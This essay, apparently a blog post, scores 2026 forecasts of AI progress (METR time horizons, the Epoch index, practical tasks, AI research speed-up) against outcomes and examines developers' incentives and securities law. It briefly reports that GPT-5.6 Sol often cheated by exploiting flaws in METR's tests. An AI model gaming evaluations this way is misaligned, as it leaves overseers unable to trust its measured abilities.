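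At the start of 2026, outsiders largely agreed on how long METR's time horizon would be in December. Greenblatt's trend line gave 16 hours. Cotra started from a trend that gave slightly under 20 hours, then raised her median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster than the long-run rate. In a comment on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, one user reported a rough poll of METR's staff. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68 percent to a horizon above 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29 percent to one above 32 hours. Interpolating between those averages gives a median of about 22 hours. The same market's median was about 20 hours before METR published its February result for Claude Opus 4.6.

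That result was 12 hours, compared with just under 5 for the best model when Cotra made her forecast. METR's suite then had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra concluded that after ten more months of progress, agents were unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. In her retraction on Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that the figure would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

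Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect a jump. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before, but a project that would take one person a year usually breaks down into pieces of a few weeks. If agents can reliably do 80-hour pieces, and other agents can divide up the work and keep good records, they might be able to handle projects of almost any length. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

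METR published its latest measurement in November, on a suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, Greenblatt's trend line was too low by 1.3 doublings, or roughly five months of progress, and Cotra's January median was too low by 0.7 doublings, or roughly three months. Her March guess may turn out slightly too high, because GPT-6 Astra dates from early September and nearly four more months at that pace would bring the best model to about 85 hours by December 31.

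None of these errors is large compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) wrote that no task in the old suite was longer than 30 hours. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent. A 35 percent cut would reduce the November figure from 40 hours to 26, and Cotra's January median would be almost exactly right. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests, and METR (2026) found that the model's result depended heavily on how those attempts were counted. METR's staff had foreseen some of these problems, and on average gave only about a 60 percent chance that the Manifold question would have a clear answer.

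The closest developer statement is OpenAI's, in a November 2025 essay, that systems able to do tasks lasting days or weeks would come "soon". A work-week task within a year fits that statement well, and better than it fits any of the outsiders' January medians. But "soon" could also have meant 2028, so OpenAI deserves less credit than someone who had written "40 hours by December".

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

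In January the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra forecast 169 for the end of 2026, almost exactly in line with that trend. In November Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, and Hong lists it and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index. The best score had therefore risen by 20 points with seven weeks of the year left, compared with the 15 points Cotra expected for the whole year.

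Five points is about four months of progress at the January rate, and roughly one doubling of the time horizon by the relationship that held when Epoch AI launched the index. Cotra's errors on the two measures are therefore about the same size. She made both because she expected the 2025 trend to continue, but it sped up.

Some of Cotra's five-point error may come from revisions to old scores. Epoch AI first scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 but listed it at 169 in November. If all scores at the upper end of the scale rose by that much, Cotra's forecast was really off by only about 2 points.

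No developer forecast the index for 2026, or the two more specific measures that Cotra predicted alongside it, although the companies were much better placed to do so. They knew how their unreleased models scored and how much computing power they had ordered for the next ones. Cotra expected a score of about 80 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark, and the best score had passed 90 percent by September. Her median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was $110 billion, with a 20 percent chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July.

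### Ten practical tasks

Cotra also named ten things that AI could not do in January. She gave five of them about an 80 percent chance of happening by the end of the year, and the other five, which were harder, about 20 percent. In mid-August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol, that did not always agree.

| Field | Task at about 80 percent | August 2026 | Task at about 20 percent | August 2026 |
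|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes, fit for a festival | Not met |
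| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The results don't simply follow how hard the tasks are for people. Several AI systems earned full marks at the Olympiad in July, yet Cotra could find no documented case of an AI organizing a party for 20 children, though every component of the task seemed to her already within reach. Fable thought somebody had probably done it without publicizing it, and Sol thought not. Cotra leaned towards Sol but allowed that an AI might manage it if someone spent more on setup and computation than a child's party is worth.

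It was easier to judge whether AI had planned a wedding from start to finish, because Cotra was sure she would have heard of the first one. She thought AI had failed because of its weak reliability and judgment, which matter more when an agent has to deal with caterers, photographers and guests for months.

Cotra's wedding forecast is one of the few that can be compared with a developer's. A system that met Anthropic's definition of powerful AI could plan a wedding, since it would do any remote work better than the most capable people. Anyone who gives powerful AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by early 2027 must give AI at least the same chance of being able to plan a wedding by then. Cotra gave it 20 percent by the end of December. Unless AI improves very quickly this winter, her forecast was the better one.

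Across the ten tasks, Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. Her own tally supports only the bottom of that range. If her probabilities were right, AI should manage five of the ten tasks by the end of the year:

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5.

Cotra scored the tasks when 60 percent of the forecast period had passed. A steady rate would have produced three successes by then, and she counted three as met or probably met. Adding the ambiguous mathematics paper makes four, a third more than expected. With so few tasks, whether AI was on schedule or well ahead depends on a single judgment about what counts as a paper. Cotra also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at those.

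### Mathematics

Cotra and OpenAI both made forecasts about AI producing original mathematics, but their terms are hard to compare. In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. Two months later, Cotra gave a 20 percent chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

When Cotra announced in August that AI had done this, several people objected that agents could not yet explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. She agreed that this made the outcome ambiguous, but considered the forecast beaten "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she made it. The autumn's proofs leave little doubt about the mathematics. The writing is also less of an obstacle now, since Anthropic published its five-page answer to the invariant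 subspace problem under Claude's name.

If the forecast counts as met, Cotra's log score is log₂ 0.20, or −2.3, compared with −1 for a forecast of 50 percent. OpenAI has no score because it gave no probability. If it expected nothing beyond very small discoveries, it must have put less than 20 percent on a top-journal paper, and Cotra was closer. If its statement was only a minimum, it may privately have given a higher probability than she did. Either way, OpenAI's public statement gave readers no more reason to expect the events of 2026 than Cotra's did.

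### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed comparison for 2026 concerns research inside the AI companies, and Greenblatt supplied both sides of it. He knew of no milestones from Anthropic on the way to powerful AI except Amodei's forecasts about code, so he derived some himself in Redwood Research's post on the company's forecast. He started from the *AI 2027* scenario and judged that the real world had reached the scenario's June 2025. AI of roughly the required ability appears 27 months later in the scenario, but Anthropic's forecast left only 17 months, from October 2025 to March 2027. He therefore compressed the scenario's events into about 60 percent of the time.

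| Date | Research engineers' speed | Length of task AI usually completes inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (starting point) | 1.3 times normal | Under two hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |

"Speed" here means how much AI benefits the company. A speed of 5 means AI helps as much as if every research engineer did everything, including meetings, five times as fast. Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look about like the March row, with an engineering speed of 1.75.

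These milestones may be unfair to Anthropic. Greenblatt assumed that the company gave powerful AI about a 50 percent chance of arriving by early 2027. Anthropic did write "we expect" in a blog post about its advice to the White House, but in the submission itself it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". If Anthropic meant only "could", it was not committed to any of these milestones.

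Figures on completed tasks are closer to Greenblatt's forecast. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They failed about 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. One of Greenblatt's examples for June was that AI would usually succeed at writing production-ready inference software for an unfamiliar chip, and OpenAI's agents were far from that five months later. They also fell a little short of Greenblatt's own expectation that AI would be completing nearly day-long tasks by December.

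Anthropic could be ahead of OpenAI here, but Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data. It has published an estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August. Cotra had given a 10 percent chance that by December 31 the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. People still led about three quarters of the work at Anthropic in August, so that was very unlikely to happen by the end of the year.

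Evidence on speed is more favorable to the fast timeline. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Fable 5, from June, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain on this task was at least as large as the roughly 1.6-fold increase in engineers' speed that Greenblatt's milestones required between March and June. But the study was a pilot with a single task, on which an AI can easily test its own work. Most research is harder to check, so the average gain across an engineer's week was probably smaller.

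The strongest evidence for the fast timeline is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Greenblatt, an outsider, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a September safety document. Anthropic's figure was closer to METR's estimate, but it described progress the company could already measure, whereas Greenblatt's was a forecast.

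These two sets of evidence are hard to reconcile. Greenblatt had estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times faster, overall progress might rise by only about 70 percent. METR's central estimate implies that AI was already speeding up progress by about that much. By Greenblatt's conversion, Anthropic's engineers would then have been working at ten times normal speed, twice the September milestone, in the same autumn that OpenAI's agents were failing more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. AI may help research in ways other than speeding up engineering, such as by helping researchers choose better experiments. Or METR's estimate, whose range extends down to 1.3, may be too high.

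### Why outsiders revised their forecasts

By March, Greenblatt had already come to expect faster progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15 percent to just under 30. He had thought progress would be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he expected a large increase in the computing power companies would use for training.

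He was most clearly wrong about software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but it was about 20 times as long, and perhaps more than 100. It was longer because an AI can write its own tests for such a task and keep fixing whatever fails, so its mistakes seldom ruin the project. In his own trials on two large software projects, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On a problem in AI research, where good ideas were scarce and experiments slow, they did between a few days' work and a little over a week's.

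Cotra revised her forecast in the same direction in March, as did the *AI 2027* authors in April, August and November. Researchers who measured how well models do without writing out their reasoning missed by even more. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes on this version of the time horizon by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, five months after the data ended.

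Outsiders also had less information. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models alone could be read as steady progress with one jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration became obvious only when METR added Anthropic's internal models. Even so, he was surprised that the result surprised so many people, including METR's own team. In his view, people inside the companies had been saying loudly for some time that progress was speeding up, and outsiders had discounted it. If he is right, part of the outsiders' error in 2026 came from giving too little weight to what developers said.

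Outsiders still give later dates than the companies do, however. In the spring, Greenblatt's median forecast for when a leading company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI was early 2031, and Cotra's was early 2030. OpenAI said again in September that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### A Nobel-level discovery by 2030

In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026, 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The two groups were asked nearly the same question in August, and its outcome is not yet known. They largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about the future.

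The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the figures show the share of people who expect the outcome, not how likely they think it is. If every employee put the chance at 60 percent and every other adult put it at 45 percent, all of the employees and none of the other adults would say they expected it, so a 15-point difference in probability would look like a 100-point gap.

The question will also be hard to settle. Nobel committees often wait decades to reward a discovery, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, where AI has done best. Some of Anthropic's staff could argue that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis already qualifies, but someone who wanted a new drug or a physical law would disagree.

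### Can one fast year rank the forecasters?

In the rows with some kind of match, neither side was clearly more accurate. OpenAI's loose phrase about tasks of days or weeks fits the outcome better than the outsiders' numbers. Cotra was more accurate on the wedding, and Greenblatt on the length of research tasks. Anthropic's fast timeline was more accurate on the overall pace of progress. In mathematics, which side was more accurate depends on what OpenAI meant.

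These rows are also far from independent. Anyone who expected the 2025 trend to continue would have forecast too low on the time horizon, the Epoch index and probably mathematics, so those three results count for little more than one. If the whole table contains about two independent tests and the two sides are equally good at forecasting, there is a 50% chance that the same side would win both.

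In a year when AI progresses quickly, whoever made the higher forecast tends to look better, whether or not they had a good reason for it. Cotra's accuracy also depended on the year. Her 2025 forecasts of scores on the AI Digest's benchmarks were too high on nearly all of them. The exception was FrontierMath, where scores jumped when OpenAI announced o3 about a week after she answered. For 2026 she was too low on both of her main measures of capability. If she had lowered her 2026 forecasts to correct for her 2025 errors, she would have missed by more.

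## Why a developer might understate or overstate

Correcting for a forecaster's past errors helps only if their cause persists. Cotra's errors changed direction from one year to the next, so she had no consistent bias to correct for. A company's interests are more stable. If the need for money makes a developer exaggerate this year, it will probably exaggerate before the next funding round too, and readers can adjust for that.

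Developers have reasons both to understate and to overstate future capabilities, so a critic can find a motive for any forecasting error after the fact. A motive explains an error only if it predicts a pattern that might not have appeared, such as a developer giving different forecast dates to different audiences in the same month.

| Incentive | Audience | Direction | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
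| Raising money | Investors | Up | Bolder forecasts before share sales |
| Hiring | Researchers | Up | Bold claims about the company's own lead |
| Winning customers | Businesses and users | Up | Claims about whatever is on sale |
| Discouraging rivals | Other developers | Up | Early announcements of models that arrive late |
| Getting governments to act | Officials | Up | Earlier dates in policy papers than elsewhere |
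| Avoiding disappointment | Users and press | Down | Cautious remarks just before a launch |
| Hiding plans | Other developers | Down | Few numbers |
| Protecting current sales | Customers | Down | Silence about the next model |
| Avoiding regulation and alarm | Officials and public | Down | Later dates in policy papers than elsewhere |
| Limiting liability | Courts | Down | Hedged filings, looser interviews |

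A spokesperson can lean without lying. Suppose a company's staff think next December's benchmark score is equally likely to be above or below 60, with a normal spread and a standard deviation of 10 points. One spokesperson talks to reviewers, who criticise a forecast for being too high three times as harshly, point for point, as for being too low. Raising the forecast f by a point is worth it until

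3 × P(score < f) = P(score > f),

which happens at the 25th percentile, or about 53. A colleague who talks to investors, and faces the opposite costs, will say 67. They hold the same belief and are 14 points apart.

### Investors, recruits and customers

Anthropic needs money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, puts its cash at $131 billion and its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The critic Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complains that before the share sale the company was also telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, a figure he treats as boasting.

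The capability forecasts don't follow the same pattern, because Amodei's dates for powerful AI moved later as the sale approached. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the trends linking computing power to ability continued "for only a year or two longer". That means mid-2027 to mid-2028, whereas the company had given the White House a date of late 2026 or early 2027. If investors were pushing him to exaggerate, the effect appeared in the forecasts of market size rather than in the dates for powerful AI.

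For a few days in September, the two companies' tone did match their finances. Anthropic was close to filing its prospectus and was telling customers that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often. OpenAI, which was further from a share sale, was restricting Astra. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, published an essay predicting AI agents that would "pay their own bills" for computing power. Axios expected both companies to keep alternating between optimism and caution. Anthropic turned cautious within the month, when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

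Outside shareholders will also have limited power to demand more optimistic forecasts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before first selling shares to the public, discloses that a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust will elect most of the directors. But the founders and staff own shares too, so they gain when the price rises.

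There is little evidence on hiring, and some of it suggests a reason to understate rather than overstate. In a footnote to his article on the code forecast, Greenblatt wrote that Anthropic's leaders had left convenient misconceptions uncorrected, most commonly among the company's own employees. The largest, in his view, was that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. People who worry about AI would rather work somewhere that seems careful, so a company that wants to recruit them has a reason to sound less ambitious than it is.

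A desire to win customers fits the record better. Amodei made his forecast about code in March 2025, weeks after Anthropic had released Claude Code, and OpenAI's boldest teasers came in the days before it put GPT-5 on sale. The timing doesn't prove a motive. Coding was also where AI was improving fastest, so an executive with no product to sell might have picked the same example.

### Announcing early to keep rivals out

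Software companies have long announced products too early, and the trade calls such products vaporware. *New Product Preannouncing Behavior* (Eliashberg and Robertson, 1988) surveyed managers in a range of industries and found that firms were more likely to announce products ahead of time if they didn't dominate their markets. A dominant firm that advertises its next product mostly takes sales away from its current one.

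Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), in *Truth or Consequences*, asked whether software firms sometimes announce release dates they know they will miss. In their model, a firm can do this to convince a rival that the market isn't worth entering. They then compared promised and actual release dates for software products announced between 1985 and 1995. The pattern was consistent with some firms using false dates to keep competitors out, but projects also slip for ordinary reasons, so no one can infer intent from a single delay.

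AI developers have done little of this. OpenAI announced its Olympiad result in July 2025 with a warning that the model would not be on sale for months, and selected partners could use Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The analogy is also loose, because "powerful AI" doesn't have a list of features that would show whether it has shipped, as a software package does. And a forecast that AI in general will soon be enormously valuable is as likely to attract rivals as to deter them.

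### Is danger the advertisement?

Critics think Anthropic's warnings are marketing. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a post on a personal blog, calls "existential risk" the company's marketing department. Warning people that a product could take over the internet also implies that the product is very powerful. Trent was responding to Amodei's September call for a slowdown, which Trent thinks would protect the leading companies.

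Karpf makes a milder version of the charge. He is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei is asking everyone to slow down while running the company that is currently winning. Karpf doesn't want the industry to police itself. Quartz had already read Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had always told the public about risks, even when people accused it of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". In his June essay, he wrote that he had warned about job losses so that governments and businesses could adapt, and denied trying to be a "prophet of doom". He also asked for a binding law under which outside testers would check every sufficiently large model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could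 block a model that failed.

A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warnings without asking for rules. But one that wanted protection from competitors might ask for exactly these rules, because a rich company can pay for testing more easily than a newcomer can. Sacrifices that Anthropic makes and its rivals don't are better evidence of its motives, and that evidence is mixed. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general sale in April. But by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it will not slow down on its own, and the only part of Amodei's plan it will carry out alone is letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

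Warnings also carry risks for Anthropic. The company told investors that its views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). That counts a little against the theory that the warnings are marketing, though a company might accept such risks for publicity, just as it spends money on advertisements.

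The theory explains why Anthropic might speak up, but a company can profit from a warning that is true. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and largely confirmed the hacking claims. Amodei's warning in September is harder to judge. According to Trent, he wrote that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could seize control of the internet and do "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Because he wrote "could", he won't be proved wrong if no such attack happens in 2027.

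If Anthropic brings its dates forward to hurry governments along, its policy papers should give earlier dates than its interviews. They did in March 2025, but in June 2026 Amodei gave a later date than before while asking for much stronger rules. OpenAI's November 2025 essay also advised governments, yet it put significant discoveries too far in the future. OpenAI may have wanted less regulation than Anthropic and chosen its dates accordingly. But an explanation that assumes whichever preference fits each company's dates can account for both early and late forecasts, so these examples do little to test it.

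### Setting a target low enough to beat

The best-documented understatement in business concerns company profits. Stock analysts forecast a listed company's earnings before it reports them, and investors reward companies that beat the forecast. Suppose analysts expect $1.10 a share in January, and managers drop pessimistic hints over the year until the forecast falls to 98 cents. If the company then reports a dollar, it beats the latest forecast by 2 cents even though it earned 10 cents less than analysts first expected.

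Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, tested whether managers talk down analysts' forecasts for gain. Forecasts moved from too high to slightly too low as the earnings announcement approached, and this decline was most pronounced where the company or its managers sold shares after the announcement. Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki (2006), in *Expectations Management and Beatable Targets*, studied managers' public guidance from 1995 to 2001. Managers were more likely to give guidance when analysts had started out optimistic. Analysts reacted quickly and were then more likely to end with a forecast that the company could meet or beat.

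If AI developers did the same, their statements would become more modest as a launch approached. That pattern isn't consistent, even within OpenAI. Altman played down GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but he promoted GPT-5 most strongly in the last weeks before its release. Anthropic's published claims about Mythos were as strong as those in its leaked drafts.

The comparison with earnings has an important limit, because AI has neither an audited outcome nor an agreed expectation. Accountants audit a company's profits, and anyone can look up what analysts expected the day before the results. An AI developer can choose which test scores to publish after it has trained the model, so it doesn't need a low forecast to make its results look impressive. Researchers can also study thousands of companies that report earnings four times a year, but only a handful of AI developers with a few big launches each.

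### Secrecy, current sales and public alarm

A company that wants to hide its plans from rivals can publish no forecast instead of a low one. Developers have mostly given no numbers, and for 2026 they published hardly any figures that an outsider could score. Sarma and colleagues expect individual companies to be reluctant to share measurements of how far AI is automating their research, because of competition and because they fear how regulators and the public would interpret them. This silence leaves the public with low expectations even though no developer has made a low forecast.

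A developer might also understate its next model to protect sales of the current one. In 1983 Osborne Computer talked about its next machines too early, dealers cancelled orders for the current one, and the company went bankrupt, although historians dispute how much the announcement contributed. OpenAI nevertheless said, five days after the date on Astra's safety report, that an unreleased model was "significantly more capable". The risk was lower for OpenAI because customers who rent a model can switch to the next one when it arrives, while Osborne's customers had to keep the computer they had bought.

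Public alarm should give developers a strong reason to play AI down. In *AI's great divergence*, Basu (2026) blames AI leaders, "veering between promises of utopia and warnings of mass unemployment", for damaging public trust and fueling the backlash against data centers. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic sounded more alarmed in the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier, either because other motives outweighed this one or because their executives were frightened.

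### What the law protects

Lawyers give companies a more concrete reason to hedge. In the United States, investors can sue a company that misled them, and a forecast that fails looks misleading in hindsight. Congress limited the danger in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a "safe harbour" for some forecasts. The conditions stand in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, and a court would take them roughly in this order:

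1. The statement must be "forward-looking". Congress included projections of revenue and other financial items, management's plans and objectives, including those for products, and the assumptions behind any of these.
2. The company must already be subject to the duty to file regular public reports when it makes the statement.
3. The occasion must not be one that Congress excluded. Initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, are on the list.
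4. The company then escapes liability in a private lawsuit by any of several routes. It wins if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. It wins if the statement was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to matter to an investor. And it wins if the investor can't prove that whoever made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading.

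For example, suppose the head of a listed developer says on a podcast, "Our next model will do a week of engineering work by June." This probably qualifies because it states an objective for a product. To use the warning route, the speaker would have to add that the statement is forward-looking, that results could differ materially, and that a named document explains why. People rarely give such warnings on podcasts. Even without them, the company would be protected unless the investor could prove that the speaker knew the statement was false.

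An executive's forecast that AI will write 90 percent of all code is about the world rather than the company, so it may not meet the safe harbour's definition of a forward-looking statement. "Our AI writes 90 percent of our code today" is a claim of present fact, which the safe harbour does not protect. Courts also tend to treat vague boasts as immaterial, so a forecast of "a big leap" is the safest legally but of no use to the public. Congress also specified that the safe harbour creates no duty to update a forecast, so an executive whose predicted date has slipped can stop mentioning it.

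Companies outside the safe harbour still have some legal protection. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, recommends careful warnings to unlisted companies as well, because under a rule that judges developed, called "bespeaks caution", a forecast with enough cautionary language is hard to call misleading.

Before a share sale, the law also restricts what a company may say in public. The company may not offer its shares before it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the commission interprets "offer" broadly, to include publicity that raises investors' interest in the shares. An unlisted company may keep publishing ordinary factual news, but this permission doesn't cover forecasts. For example, Anthropic's June 1 notice that it had submitted a confidential draft filing gives no price or number of shares and doesn't mention its technology (Anthropic,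 2026). Amanda Rose, a law professor, told the commission that excluding public offerings from the safe harbour prevents nearly all public projections by management at the time of a sale.

Amodei published long essays on AI policy in June, September and November, and the first included a date for powerful AI. The essays are arguments about law and danger, which his lawyers could defend as something other than an offer of shares. Still, the rules did not stop capability forecasts before the sale.

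The record also contradicts the simple theory that fear of lawsuits keeps forecasts down. If that were true, Google should have made the boldest forecasts, because its parent company, Alphabet, has been listed for the whole period and could use the safe harbour throughout. The boldest forecasts came instead from Altman, Amodei and Musk, whose companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were unlisted when they made their best-known ones. An unlisted company has far fewer shareholders who might sue and no daily share price for a remark to move, which probably matters more than the safe harbour does.

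### What Anthropic told investors

Liability has a clearer effect on documents. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, outside the safe harbour, and its lawyers filled it with warnings. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the most striking warning, that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

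| Subject | Prospectus, as quoted by journalists | Essays and policy papers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of powerful AI | No date in the quoted passages | Late 2026 or early 2027 (March 2025); likely after "a year or two" more of the same trends (June 2026) |
| AI doing AI research | Models write "a large and growing share" of the code and "increasingly perform our research" | The law should set a speed limit before AI fully takes over its own improvement (November 2026) |
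| Keeping AI under control | The ability to measure whether models behave as intended "may decline" | Serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind" biological ones (June 2026) |
| Pace of progress | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures | Developers must slow down (September 2026) |

Mills calls the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus the wildest in the history of public offerings, while Mowshowitz thinks the company played the danger down "quite a lot". Both can be right, because the filing is extreme compared with Meta's but milder than Amodei's essays. Nolan notes that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Mowshowitz says the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in impersonal language.

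This difference between audiences is among the clearest in the record, and it weakens the theory that Anthropic warns of danger to promote itself. If such warnings helped sell shares, the company would have given investors more of them. The warnings it did give investors are poor evidence of sincerity, since companies protect themselves by disclosing every risk their lawyers can think of.

The row on AI research is the most awkward for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in the prospectus is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed principles for AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists one of them as a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement. A company can consistently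 plan to beat its rivals while asking for a speed limit, but an investor who read only the prospectus and a legislator who read only the essay would come away with different ideas of what Anthropic expects to happen.

Legal caution also bears on Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for faster research, which Cotra thinks it had already crossed. Saying "may" can itself create legal risk. In a 2021 case over a software flaw at Google, an American appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as only possible when it has already come about. If Anthropic's staff had been sure that they were past the threshold, a careful lawyer would have had a reason to remove "may". That makes an honest disagreement about the threshold somewhat more likely than a deliberate understatement.

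### Errors that need no motive

Much of this misstatement could happen even if a developer had nothing to gain from it. Staff see the newest results first, and often the best ones. If one team at Anthropic has AI write 90 percent of its code, people hear about that team, and an executive who asks around will overestimate the average. People also misjudge their own experience. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomized trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. An executive who asked these programmers in good faith and repeated their answer would have unintentionally exaggerated the tools' benefits. Today's tools are far better, but programmers still have no easy way to know how long a job would have taken without them.

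Forecasters who extrapolate from recent progress guess too high just after a jump, because they expect another, and too low after a slow period. OpenAI forecast "very small discoveries" at the end of a slow period in its pretraining results.

Committees soften official texts even when no member wants to mislead. Suppose five reviewers have to approve a forecast date. Each has an unbiased estimate with a typical error of six months, and each refuses to approve a date earlier than their own estimate. The company then publishes the latest of the five, which on average is about seven months later than the unbiased date. As this would predict, OpenAI's November 2025 paper was more cautious than Altman's essay that June. But Anthropic's submission to the White House gave an earlier date than its chief executive did in person, so softening can't explain every difference between official texts and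 executives' statements.

A company that has honestly misjudged the technology will make the same error with every audience, while one that shades its forecasts to suit its interests will give different audiences different answers at the same time. The best evidence of shading comes from Anthropic's forecasts in March 2025 and October 2026, which it shaded in opposite directions, giving the government earlier timelines and investors milder predictions.

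### Outsiders have incentives too

The log score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, but a contest may not. Suppose ten people all think an event is 70 percent likely, and only the top scorer wins a prize, with ties settled by a draw. If all ten answer 70, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. Someone who answers 99 instead wins alone if the event happens, which raises their chance to 70 percent. That answer lowers their expected log score by about 1.1 bits, but a person who wants the prize will accept the loss. Contests for a single prize therefore encourage extreme forecasts in both directions.

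Reputation discourages professional forecasters from revising their predictions. Someone known for early dates gets less attention after moving them later, and a well-known sceptic is embarrassed by moving them earlier. To its credit, *AI 2027* has publicly revised its dates in both directions within a year.

Traders with a stake in AI companies can distort a prediction market even without inside knowledge. An engineer whose savings are in her employer's shares might bet against fast progress as insurance and not mind losing, which lowers the price of a bet on fast progress. An investor who wants to create excitement about AI might raise that price by betting on fast progress, which would cost only a few hundred dollars in a thin market. Nobody has shown that either happens often enough to matter.

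Leakers want attention, and they get it by exaggerating either progress or the lack of it. People are more likely to repeat "It reached general intelligence" or "progress has hit a wall" than "it's about 15 percent better." The leaks that people remember fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence for it because people would forget a dull leak anyway.

### Proposals for better forecasts

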